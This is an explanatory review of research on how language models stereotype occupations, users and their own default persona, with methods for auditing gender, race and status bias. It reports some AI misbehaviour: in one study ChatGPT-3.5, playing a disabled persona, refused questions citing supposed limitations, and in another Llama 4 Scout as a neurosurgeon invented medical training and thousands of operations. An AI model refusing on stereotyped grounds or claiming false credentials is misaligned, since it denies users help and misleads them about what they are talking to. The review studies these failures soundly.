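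A model's answers vary randomly, so one answer per role is weak evidence. Diep ran 50 conversations for every combination of model and role. Each conversation contained four questions, but the 200 answers per combination are not independent, because once a model has described its medical training, its later answers in that conversation tend to be consistent with that claim. Small changes in wording can also change the result, so researchers should phrase each role in several ways and average the results.

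Audits should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers every question correctly as a surgeon, but as a cleaner refuses half of them and answers the rest correctly. Counting refusals as errors gives the cleaner an accuracy of 50%, which wrongly suggests that the model reasoned badly in that role. Leaving them out gives 100%, which hides the difference between the roles. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the accuracy of the remaining answers avoids both problems.

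Researchers often use a second model to score the answers, and its errors can distort the comparison. Diep labelled 200 answers by hand and estimated that the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, saw an acknowledgement that was not there about 9% of the time and missed a real one about 2.6% of the time. If $q$ is the rate that the judge reports, $f$ its rate of false alarms and $m$ its rate of misses, the true rate is

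$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-f-m}$$

This lowers the financial advisor's rate from 35.4% to about 30%. It lowers the neurosurgeon's from 3.8% to −5.9%, and a rate can't be negative, so the judge apparently raised fewer false alarms about neurosurgeons than about the answers that Diep checked. A judge whose error rate varies between roles could create a difference that looks like a stereotype, so the researcher should check a sample from every role by hand.

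The score must also be able to detect stereotypes. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, relied on a finding from psychology that people describe behaviour in more abstract language when it fits a stereotype. They asked six open models to write about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who isn't, and one with some random trait. The models' language was about equally abstract in all three cases, and it stayed that way when they wrote as a socialist or a baby boomer instead of a generic assistant. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are stereotyped. But their measure barely distinguished stereotyped descriptions from random ones, so it may be insensitive, and in that case it could not have detected an effect of the personas either.

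### Describing a nurse, being a nurse and advising a nurse

An auditor can bring a role into a prompt in three ways, and each tests something different.

| Prompt | Example | What a difference between roles would show |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | "Write a short profile of a nurse." | Whom the model imagines in the job |
| Be | "You are a nurse. How would you handle this complaint?" | How playing the role changes the model's own answers |
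| Advise | "I'm a nurse. What salary should I ask for?" | How the model treats a user who has the job |

A model could make every nurse in its stories a woman and still give male and female nurses the same advice. It could also play a nurse without becoming more motherly. Prompts for stories, advice and role-play all test whether the model uses a stereotype, but they don't test the Assistant's default identity, because even when the model plays a nurse, it does so on instruction.

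### The workers that models invent

In August 2026, one researcher asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to invent characters with various occupations and to use their first idea. Many of the characters fitted stereotypes. Surgeons, chief executives and engineers were men, while nurses, teachers and assistants were women. The models often named housekeepers Maria and gave convenience-store workers Indian surnames such as Patel. Nail-salon staff were Vietnamese, and valedictorians, the top students in an American graduating class, were mostly Asian.

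These were small, informal tests. The researcher decided what counted as a stereotype partly by personal judgement and partly by asking a Claude model from the same family as one of the models tested. Asking for a first idea also encourages the most typical character, so the results show which characters the models produce most readily but not how often they would produce others.

*Generating the Modal Worker* measured this on a much larger scale, with older models. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each generated 10,000 workers for each of 41 occupations, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated 1,000 per occupation. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%.

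In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and job, the model reversed the occupation's real gender majority, and 20 of those reversals favoured women. Only 23% of American chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics. The study attributes such reversals to developers' attempts to make outputs more diverse, which may have overcorrected.

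In the pooled results, women's share of the median occupation was 6.1 percentage points too low, but only Gemini put it too low. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral put it 7 to 11 points too high.

Ethnic distortions were larger. On average, the models underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. Mistral overrepresented Asian biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overrepresented Asian librarians by 82. Black workers were almost absent from many occupations, and GPT-4 placed them mainly in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

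Always choosing the most common group would explain some single-gender occupations, but not Mistral's Asian biologists. Its share of White biologists was 84 percentage points below the real share, so at least 84% of real biologists must be White, and choosing the majority would have produced White biologists. The theory of Bordalo and colleagues fits better, since it requires only that Asians be more common among biologists than in other jobs. Diversity training might explain the shortage of White workers, but it is unlikely to explain the shortage of Black workers.

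The same models' stereotypes mostly did not extend to pay. Three of the four usually gave their fictional men and women identical salaries, although in the U.S. occupations with enough data, men typically earn about $7,600 a year more than women in the same job.

To tell whether an ethnic stereotype belongs to an occupation, an audit should also run the same prompt with the occupation left out. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent the person who had given those answers. GPT-4o made about 99% of these people White, although its predecessor GPT-4 had underrepresented White workers when the prompt named an American job.

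The gender GPT-4o gave its invented people also varied with their personality. It made 29% of them non-binary, but 89% when Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that combines hostility with disregard for convention. GPT-3.5 made fewer than 1% non-binary in either case. Even two models from the same developer can differ greatly in their stereotypes or in how they express them.

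### Whether models treat users like their characters

The researcher who ran the August 2026 tests also gave users the names of the invented characters. When the models wrote stories based only on a character's name, José earned about $42,000 a year and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that each had $4,000 a month.

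Another test varied signs of the user's social class. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, while the other mentioned working double shifts and struggling to heat an apartment. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request. Gemini suggested about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, a difference of about 2%. When the researcher asked Gemini what each user already earned, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 would not estimate an income, but it named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

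Gemini may have inferred the users' class and kept it out of its advice, or it may have estimated their income only when the researcher asked about it afterward. Asking first would not show which happened, because the question might lead the model to use an estimate it would not otherwise have made. A probe on an open model could show whether the activations already distinguish the two users while the model is writing its advice.

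In a medical test, users with different names described chest symptoms, and none of the 40 responses dismissed the symptoms as probably nothing. This is evidence only against large differences, because the test used at least six names, which leaves fewer than seven responses per name on average. A model that dismissed one group's symptoms 30% of the time would still give seven careful answers in a row about 8% of the time.

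Questions of taste gave different results. A user who wrote "hii" with a smiling emoji and asked for a book got more romance and romantic comedy, while one who asked bluntly got more science fiction and thrillers. The models also tended to describe the first user as a woman. Travel advice emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure, surfing and nightlife for those who seemed masculine. Gender may not be the cause, since a person who writes playfully may want a lighter book. A better test would keep the style the same and change only the name.

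The researcher suggests that post-training left the stereotypes in place but restricted where the models apply them. The models would then avoid varying a salary by class, which looks like discrimination, but still vary a book list by gender, which can pass for personal service. This would explain the results, but the restriction isn't complete, since GPT-5's career advice did change with the sport a user played. The advice can also depend on how the model learns about the user. In the August tests, users who said they were women received advice adapted to their gender, but a woman's name at the end of the same request didn't have this effect.

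Older and smaller models did change their salary advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) had users state their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and ask four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, what salary to request for a job in Denver. They collected 30 answers for each combination and compared 400 pairs of users. The advice differed significantly in 111 pairs, compared with about 20 expected by chance. In some of these pairs, the models advised women to request substantially less than men. When the researchers combined traits, the models suggested significantly higher salaries to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

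The two tests differed in more than the models, so they don't show whether newer models have stopped doing this. In Sorokovikova and colleagues' test, users stated who they were, and the prompt demanded a single dollar figure with no explanation. In the August test, users only hinted at their class. Running the Denver prompts on current models would show how much has changed.

### What changes when the model plays the part

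*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of models in assigned roles. The study gave four models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics, not profession, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disabled people are worse at mathematics. But when it played a physically disabled person, its average score across the subjects was 33% lower than when it played an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as the disabled person, it declined to answer, citing the persona's supposed limitations. When it played a religious person, its accuracy in college chemistry was 69% lower than when it played an unspecified human.

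The wording of the prompts encouraged this. One prompt told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", without saying what those were. The instruction alone did not lower scores, since the model scored as well when told to be "a human" as with no persona. The low scores resulted from the instruction combined with the model's negative stereotype of the group.

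Gupta and colleagues count a persona as biased if its score drops significantly on at least one set of questions. By this measure, 80% of personas were biased in the main version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4 Turbo. But each persona was tested on 24 sets of questions, so it could show a drop on one of them by chance. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, about 46% of personas would show at least one. The size of the drops is therefore more informative than the number of personas affected, and chance cannot explain drops as large as those for the disabled and religious personas.

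Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no such effect two years later. They gave four models personas with prompts such as "You are a Hispanic person" and asked them multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only 5 were statistically significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. The same models that gave different people different salary advice showed nearly the same knowledge whichever persona they played. Newer models may be less prone to this stereotype, but the test also gave them less opportunity to show it. The prompt did not ask them to imitate the persona's abilities, and it allowed only a single-letter answer, so they could not refuse and explain why.

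Professional roles seem to affect a model's manner more than its knowledge. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models a range of personas, including six occupations, and had them answer surveys, write essays and chat. GPT-4o then judged the responses for traits that the prompt had not mentioned. In Qwen 2.5 32B, every occupation except the economist seemed extroverted. This may be evidence of only one stereotype, because the models sounded happy, agreeable and conscientious in most roles. Some of the extroversion may also be their usual manner, and only the economist clearly departed from it.

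These traits also showed up more consistently in surveys and essays than in chat, where the models expressed an assigned trait no more consistently than an unassigned one. An audit that relies on personality questionnaires could therefore exaggerate how stereotyped a role seems to an ordinary user.

### Personality and gender in English and Hindi

A role prompt often specifies a personality as well as a job, and both can be hard to separate from gender. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan, as professionals in India for *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*. The prompts varied the writer's job, gender and personality. Half of the 50 jobs were stereotypically male, such as carpenter, and half stereotypically female, such as nurse.

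Kumar and colleagues scored each sentence much as WEAT scores a word, by subtracting its similarity to stereotypically female language ("empathetic", "supports") from its similarity to stereotypically male language ("decisive", "dominates"). They used the most extreme sentence score as the score for the whole text. Without any personality in the prompt, texts leaned male in both languages, and more strongly in Hindi for five of the six models. Manipulative and psychopathic personalities moved the texts further toward the male side, but agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness had effects of similar size in the same direction. The paper's abstract obscures this similarity by contrasting the dark traits with socially desirable ones. Only openness and emotionality moved the texts toward the female side. Several traits had a larger effect than stating the writer's gender.

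These scores may reflect the word lists more than gender. If "dominates" counts as male, a scheming nurse will score as masculine even if the model does not associate scheming with men. The result for agreeableness is odder, because the female list contains words such as "cooperative". Each trait had a high and a low version, and the main results appear to combine them, so disagreeable characters may explain part of the result. Or the score may reflect something other than gender, such as how forcefully the writer expresses any personality.

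In the human check, three annotators compared 100 pairs of texts and judged the text with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. They did not have to say whether the stereotype was male or female, so the check supports the claim that personality increases stereotyping but not the claim about its direction.

### Why gendered words do not reveal a gendered self

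A simpler method is to count gendered words such as "he", "she", "husband" and "mother". Diep did this for the 12,800 answers that the 16 models gave in professional roles, and 87.7% contained none of the counted words. The table compares the roles and includes the share of answers in which the model acknowledged being an AI.

| Role | Acknowledged being an AI | Any gendered word | Only male words | Only female words |
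|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 60.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

The gendered words in the answers lean male for the musician and the restaurant owner (the small business in the prompt) and are neutral for the neurosurgeon, but this doesn't establish the speaker's gender, because the count includes every person an answer mentions. A neurosurgeon may write about a patient and her family, and a musician about the men who taught him. A gendered word may not even match the speaker's gender. "My wife and I opened the restaurant" contains only a female word, but the speaker is more likely to be a man. Diep warns that the figures are not evidence of the model's own gender.

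The absence of gendered words is equally weak evidence. English speakers can talk about themselves at length without revealing their gender, because "I" is the same for everyone. The models said they were AIs most often in the financial advisor role, which may explain its low figure, since an AI describing its training has little reason to mention relatives or patients.

Hindi offers a better test because many of its verb forms agree with the subject's gender, so a woman and a man use different endings when describing their working day. A researcher could ask a model to describe its day in Hindi as a nurse and as an engineer, without stating a gender, and count only the first-person verbs, to exclude those about patients and relatives. Masculine forms are a common default, so the difference between the jobs would matter more than the total. Kumar and colleagues' texts already include Hindi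 writing by professionals with no stated gender, so a first attempt would take little work. The test would show the gender of the nurse the model is playing, which need not be the Assistant's.

### Whether an expert persona knows more

Status raises a different question. Telling a model that it is an expert could make its answers more accurate, or it could only make them sound more authoritative. *Principled Personas* (2025) sets a minimum standard, which is that a model playing an expert in the relevant field should do at least as well as the same model with no persona:

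$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{expert}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{no persona}}\ge 0$$

In recent results, expert prompts do not consistently improve a model's answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a general expert prompt barely raised the average score on 850 requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation of a concept, it lowered the score from 4.435 to 4.330. The expert's explanations contained more terminology and hedging, which made them seem more expert but harder to read. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes research in which expert prompts improved tone and safety but reduced factual accuracy, with the largest losses in the models best trained to follow instructions.

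The largest gains are in medicine, but there is reason to doubt them. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), playing an emergency physician or nurse raised models' accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases, but medical personas often lowered it by about 10 points on primary care cases. The role may have changed how readily the models treated a case as urgent rather than improved their medical judgement.

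A professional role could change a model's accuracy without making it better at telling urgent cases from others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with no role labels 70% of urgent cases and 20% of non-urgent cases as urgent. In the role of an emergency physician, it labels 95% of urgent cases and 45% of non-urgent cases as urgent. The gap between the two rates is 50 points with or without the role, so by that measure the role has not helped the model tell the cases apart. If 90% of emergency cases are urgent, the role raises accuracy there from 71% to 91%. If 30% of primary care cases are urgent, it lowers accuracy there from 77% to 67%. Auditors can check for this by reporting, for each role, how often the model misses urgent cases and how often it labels non-urgent cases as urgent.

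Auditors should also compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. If an expert role raised confidence from 70% to 85% while accuracy stayed at 70%, the role would have changed only how confident the model sounded. *The Persona Paradox* instead found that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved with the role in emergency cases and worsened in primary care. That would happen if the role changed the models' accuracy but left their confidence much the same. The models would then have been about as confident even where the role made them less accurate.

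Users may trust an expert persona more than its accuracy warrants. In one of Diep's conversations, Llama 4 Scout, playing the neurosurgeon, described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. A biography like this gives a patient a reason to believe the answer, even though it adds no knowledge. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" to the prompt raised the share of answers in which the models acknowledged being an AI only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling the models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised it to 66.6%.

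None of these experiments isolates the effect of status, because an expert has relevant training as well as rank. The emergency nurse's gains suggest that the specialty matters even without a physician's rank. To test status more directly, a researcher could have the model play a senior hospital doctor and a hospital porter and answer questions that neither job prepares anyone for, such as history questions. If the model refused more often, made more mistakes or expressed less confidence as the porter, it would be using a stereotype about status or education. Giving both characters the same history degree would help show which of the two it was using.

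## Testing the gender, race and status of the default assistant

To find out whether the default Assistant has a social identity of its own, researchers have to test it without assigning it a role such as surgeon or nurse. They have made it state a gender, had it draw itself as a human, checked which groups' answers its ordinary answers resemble, and asked people how they perceive it. The results often conflict, partly because each method also measures something else, such as a trained reply, an assumption about any unnamed person, or the raters' own stereotypes.

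### Making the Assistant choose a gender

When users ask about gender, chatbots usually reply that they are AIs and don't have one. Forcing them to choose gets past that reply, but the answers are unstable. In Opper's *Are you rather a boy or a girl?*, an informal poll of chatbots on an AI company's website, 8 of 11 models chose "boy", including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. In Opper's *As the AI that you are, If you had to choose*, all four models chose "female", including those same two. In two other polls with nearly identical wording, four of six models chose "man" (Opper's *What gender is most approximate to you*) and four of six chose "female" (Opper's *What closest approximates your sex*).

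Each poll counted a single final vote per model, and in the last two the models had read one another's arguments before casting it. Eleven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. "Boy" was also the first option, and Grok explained that it was selecting option A because it had to select something. A researcher can measure this effect by asking many times in both orders. Let $f_1$ be the share of "girl" answers when "girl" comes first and $f_2$ the share when it comes second:

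$$\text{lean}=\frac{f_1+f_2}{2},\qquad \text{order effect}=f_1-f_2$$

If a model chose "girl" 70% of the time in one order and 20% in the other (invented figures), its average across the two orders would be 45%, close to even. Someone who tested only the second order would report that the model identified as a boy 80% of the time.

The models' explanations also suggest that their answers may come from general knowledge rather than from how they represent themselves. Claude Fable 5 chose "boy" because Claude is traditionally a man's name, while Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "girl" because many voice assistants have female voices. Anyone could use the same facts to guess another chatbot's gender. A better test would give the model a different name in the prompt and also ask it about rival chatbots. If Claude switched to "girl" when the prompt called it Clara, that would show its answer depended on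 the name.

Systematic studies with repeated sampling exist mainly for older models, and they used questionnaires. The Bem Sex-Role Inventory, from the 1970s, asks people to rate how well they are described by stereotypically masculine traits, such as assertiveness, and stereotypically feminine ones, such as compassion. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) gave it to several models repeatedly. Most results were "undifferentiated", with a slight lean toward "masculine", and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 ever scored as "feminine". *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) repeated the test at three levels of randomness and found masculine scores slightly higher than feminine ones at each, such as 5.40 against 4.90 at the middle level. These differences are small, and because the test measures traits, a woman who runs a company could easily score as masculine.

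Questionnaire scores may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on four moral scales with their behaviour and found only negative or weakly positive correlations. Even a model's basic claims about what it is can depend on how the prompt is framed. The model in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but described a human's day when the prompt called for a diary.

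A researcher can also train away a model's stock reply that it is an AI, rather than force a choice. *What am I, if not an AI?*, an informal experiment, rewarded two small chat models for not identifying themselves as language models, without telling them what to be. Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B became a wider range of people, mostly rural, working-class Americans.

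Mistral's new persona closely matches Scott Alexander's prediction that a helpful assistant should lean female and Christian. But this kind of training tends to settle on whichever successful answer a model finds first, so the consistency across runs may exaggerate how strongly the model originally leaned that way. The reward also favoured engaging answers, which may have encouraged colourful life stories. Llama, which its developer also trained to be helpful, did not settle on the same woman. Repeating the experiment with a model trained less for helpfulness would show whether helpfulness training contributed to the persona.

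### Self-portraits and an imagined education

In 2025 the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked GPT-4o to draw itself as a human. It kept drawing a white man with brown hair, a beard and glasses, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man*. It drew the same man when Paleka asked for a manga, a comic book or a tarot card. When Gizmodo's journalists asked the chatbot how it conceived of itself, without asking for a human, it described a being made of flowing data and drew non-human figures.

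Paleka suggested three explanations. OpenAI might have chosen a default face to keep the model from drawing real people, its staff might have given the model a particular person's face as a joke, or the man might have emerged from the training data. If he emerged from the training data, GPT-4o might draw him whenever nobody specifies a person's appearance, or it might associate him with itself.

Some evidence supports the generic-person explanation. Amidei and colleagues found that the people whom models invented from personality questionnaires were on average 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in major US cities, and nearly all of those invented by GPT-4o were white. Paleka's man would fit this description, but his gender is harder to explain this way. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT wrote 40 replies about a character of unspecified gender and used "she" in 22, "he" in 15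 and no pronoun in 3. This split is too even to show a default gender in text, although the model's pictures may still have one.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could request several hundred pictures each of "a person", "a helpful person", "a programmer" and "yourself as a human", then have people who don't know the prompts record each figure's apparent gender and race. If 90% of the self-portraits and 90% of the pictures of "a person" showed white men, the model's default picture of a person would be enough to explain the self-portraits. If only the self-portraits and the pictures of programmers mostly showed white men, the model might be drawing the kind of person it associates with AI. A developer's deliberate choice is harder to rule out from outside, but it would be less likely if other companies' models also drew themselves as white men.

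Questions about an imaginary past produce similar details. *Story Imprinting* reports that when asked in September 2026 where it would have gone to university, ChatGPT often answered MIT. The paper cites this, along with Paleka's portraits, as evidence that the Assistant may have a self-image that its training did not directly specify. *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* describes a Claude that loves Caffè Strada, a café in Berkeley, lists *The Feynman Lectures* among its favourite books and sometimes claims to have a Japanese wife. According to the essay, developers leave much of the Assistant's character unspecified and the model fills in the rest. The essay's author once described a character as half French, and the model playing her began talking about wine and cheese for no apparent reason.

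These anecdotes suggest an educated man in the technology industry, closer to the stereotype of a chatbot developer than to that of a secretary. But nobody has reported how often these answers occur, and MIT is an obvious guess for any imaginary person who knows a lot about computers. Asking where a very knowledgeable friend would have studied would provide a baseline. Questions about parents' jobs or a first summer job would test social class more directly, since an elite university indicates both talent and privilege. In the experiment with fictional characters, the Assistant picked up more habits from those with elite-university mugs and sweatshirts. This is stronger evidence about status because it doesn't rely on what the Assistant says about itself.

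### Whose answers the default answers resemble

Another approach is to compare a model's ordinary answers with its answers as a member of a particular group. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) tested five small models on 100 social scenarios, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation. The model played one character, Blake, and replied to another, Alex. The baseline prompt gave neither character a demographic identity. Other prompts specified, for example, both characters' races or both characters' religions.

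Tan and Lee turned each reply into a vector of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. If $e_0$ is the vector for the baseline reply and $e_g$ the vector for the reply with stated identities, the distance between them is

$$C=1-\cos(e_g,e_0)$$

Tan and Lee averaged this distance over the 100 scenarios and treated the identity with the smallest average as the model's default, because it changes the reply least. They also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply was more helpful, honest and harmless than the baseline. The table shows which of Blake's identities produced the extreme results, and in how many of the five models.

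| Trait | Reply changed least | Reply judged worst | Reply judged best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Middle-aged (4) | Old (4) | Middle-aged (3) |
| Disability | Able-bodied (5) | Mentally disabled (4) | Able-bodied (3) |
| Gender | Male (2), female (2) | Male (5) | Non-binary (3) |
| Nationality | Native-born (4) | Native-born (3) | Immigrant (4) |
| Race | Caucasian (3) | Hispanic or Caucasian (4) | Mixed results |
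| Religion | Atheist (4) | Atheist (5) | Buddhist (3) |

The paper's abstract describes the default persona as male, but Blake's gender was evenly split. The result was clearer for Alex, the person Blake was talking to, who was male in all four models where a male or female Blake was closest to the baseline. The name may partly explain this, even though Tan and Lee chose it as unisex. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, ChatGPT named male characters "Alex" more often than anything else.

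A small distance doesn't show that the model identifies with a group. Able-bodied was the only default shared by all five models, probably because people rarely mention that someone is able-bodied. Stating it in the prompt adds little to what any character description already implies. The same could be true of being native-born or, in American text, white. Linguists call such a category unmarked, because speakers mention only departures from it.

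A model can treat male as the default gender for story characters without having a gender itself. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue a sentence about an animal thousands of times. GeekWire reports that across 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters were neutral, 41% male and 2% female, so about 95% of those with a gender were male. The researchers suspect that developers encouraged neutral wording to avoid bias, and that this almost eliminated female characters.

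The distance also depends on how strongly a model stereotypes the way a group talks. When Blake was old and Alex young, Gemma 2 9B added words such as "honey" and "kid", which moved the replies far from the baseline. If the model doesn't stereotype a group's speech, the replies for that group would stay close to the baseline, so the group would look like the default whether or not the model assumed that Blake belonged to it.

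Blake is also a human character, so the experiment doesn't test the Assistant directly. A researcher could adapt it by collecting the Assistant's ordinary answers ($A$), the answers of an unspecified person played by the same model ($P$), and its answers as a man and as a woman. The Assistant's lean toward women, beyond that of any unspecified person, would be

$$L=\big[C(A,\text{man})-C(A,\text{woman})\big]-\big[C(P,\text{man})-C(P,\text{woman})\big]$$

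Suppose the Assistant's answers are 0.20 from the man's and 0.17 from the woman's, and the unspecified person's answers are 0.12 from the man's and 0.14 from the woman's. Then $L = 0.03-(-0.02)=0.05$. The unspecified person is slightly closer to the man, but the Assistant is closer to the woman, which an unmarked male norm could not explain. Strong stereotypes about how men or women talk would affect both differences and largely cancel out.

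### How people perceive chatbots

Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five experiments with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a short video of ChatGPT providing information, writing, coding or summarising. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male. In the second, some participants could also answer "neutral". Of these, 93% did, 7% chose male and none chose female. People's answers, like the models', depend heavily on whether they can decline to choose a gender.

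In two further experiments, participants gave ChatGPT a human first name and then said which gender the name suggested. Of the names that suggested a gender, 81% were male in one experiment and 85% in the other. The most popular name was Chad, which sounds like "ChatGPT", but excluding every name that began with "Ch" lowered the figures only to 78% and 83%.

In the last experiment, 300 people watched ChatGPT either summarise a text or comfort a user, then rated its gender on an eight-point scale with a midpoint of 4.5. The average rating was 4.13, on the male side, for summarising and 4.83, on the female side, for emotional support. (The paper prints the scale's labels the other way round, but the direction given here agrees with its other results.) Wong and Kim attribute the reversal to stereotypes that link men with competence and women with warmth.

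A more recent survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), found a weaker lean toward seeing chatbots as male. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6% saw them as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male.

All of these results could come from the participants rather than the chatbot. In the first naming experiment, researchers told participants only that ChatGPT was an AI chatbot that could hold conversations, so the male names reflected what they already believed about such systems. Testing how the model's own writing affects perception requires varying that writing and seeing how people react.

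### Conversations with a masculine or feminine model

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, did this in October 2026 with 1,060 American adults. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and knew they were talking to an AI. For each chat, the system prompt told the model how masculine or feminine its language should be, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). The researchers also randomly assigned a topic (sports, relationships or commuting) or left it open. After each chat, the participant rated the model on the same scale and explained the rating. The table gives the averages over 5,264 usable chats.

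| Instruction to the model | Value on the scale | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

Participants noticed the difference, but their ratings covered less than half of the scale. On average, they rated a model told to be very masculine as only slightly masculine. This may be because they disagreed with one another, hesitated to rely on stereotypes, or interpreted words such as "very" differently from the model.

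With the neutral instruction, the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. This lean is unlikely to be due to chance (the standard error was 0.048), but it is small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.30 and a median of exactly 3. The neutral chats were also rated closer to the slightly masculine ones (a gap of 0.46) than to the slightly feminine ones (0.79). So the models seem to have changed their style more to sound slightly feminine than slightly masculine, or else people notice feminine cues more readily.

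The topic mattered mainly when the instruction was masculine, in which case chats about sports seemed the most masculine and chats about relationships the least. Participants' gender made little difference when the instruction was extreme. With the milder instructions, women found the models slightly more masculine than men did, though for the neutral instruction this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

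Participants cited both style and subject matter in their explanations. Models with feminine instructions wrote longer messages with words like "aww" and "sweetie", which some people found warm and others annoying. Models with masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct messages, which some found logical and others rude. One participant rated a model with the "very feminine" instruction as slightly masculine because it could discuss mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another counted football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

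Fadaei and colleagues warn against treating the neutral condition as the models' default, because the models were prompted to be neutral. They were also instructed to chat like a human, keep messages to 200 characters and avoid emojis. If people associate short, plain messages with men, those rules alone could have produced the lean toward masculine ratings. An eighth condition with no gender instruction or length limit would come much closer to the Assistant that users normally meet. An average rating of about 3.5 in that condition, for example, would mean that the default Assistant comes across much like a model trying to sound slightly feminine.

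### Does a helpful assistant lean female?

Alexander's prediction has little support as a general claim about current chatbots. Mistral's Catholic woman fits it, as do some of the polls and Claude's remark to Alexander that it felt more female than male. GPT-4o's self-portraits, the older questionnaires and most people's perceptions tend to go against it. Some of Tan and Lee's models fit the prediction and others did not.

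The underlying argument, that one trait brings others with it, could still be right, but it implies a female Assistant only if the model associates helpfulness with women. Tan and Lee's quality ratings come close to measuring that association in advance. All five models gave their worst-rated replies when playing men and when playing atheists, while their best-rated replies most often came from non-binary characters and from Buddhists. If the ratings capture that association, training for helpfulness should move a model away from men, but not necessarily toward women or Christians. But the ratings came from another model, whose choices agreed only moderately with those of human judges (a kappa of 0.447, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they may partly reflect that model's own stereotypes.

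Some of the Assistant's work also shows warmth and some shows competence, and in Wong and Kim's last experiment people's impressions depended on which kind they had just seen. The model may change too, since Lu and colleagues found that conversations about emotional problems drew models away from their usual Assistant persona.

To tell a stable identity from an effect of the task, a researcher would have to apply all four measures to the same version of one model, once after it had helped with code and once after it had comforted someone. If the Assistant had inherited a secretary's supposed femininity, it should lean female both times, and more so than an unspecified person played by the same model. If it leaned male after coding and female after comforting, the model's stereotypes about the two tasks would explain the result without the Assistant having a gender of its own.

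## Testing whether a change of persona changes the stereotypes beneath it

A short prompt can make a chatbot sound kinder, more anxious or less honest. If a model has learned that kind people are less prejudiced, a kind persona might also make its answers less stereotyped, without retraining. Or the model might express the same stereotypes in a friendlier tone.

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. They based their personas on HEXACO, a psychological model of personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They wrote a high and a low persona for each trait, twelve in all. For example, the highly agreeable persona forgives wrongs, judges others leniently and controls its temper, while the disagreeable one holds grudges and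 angers easily. For comparison, each model also took every test without a persona.

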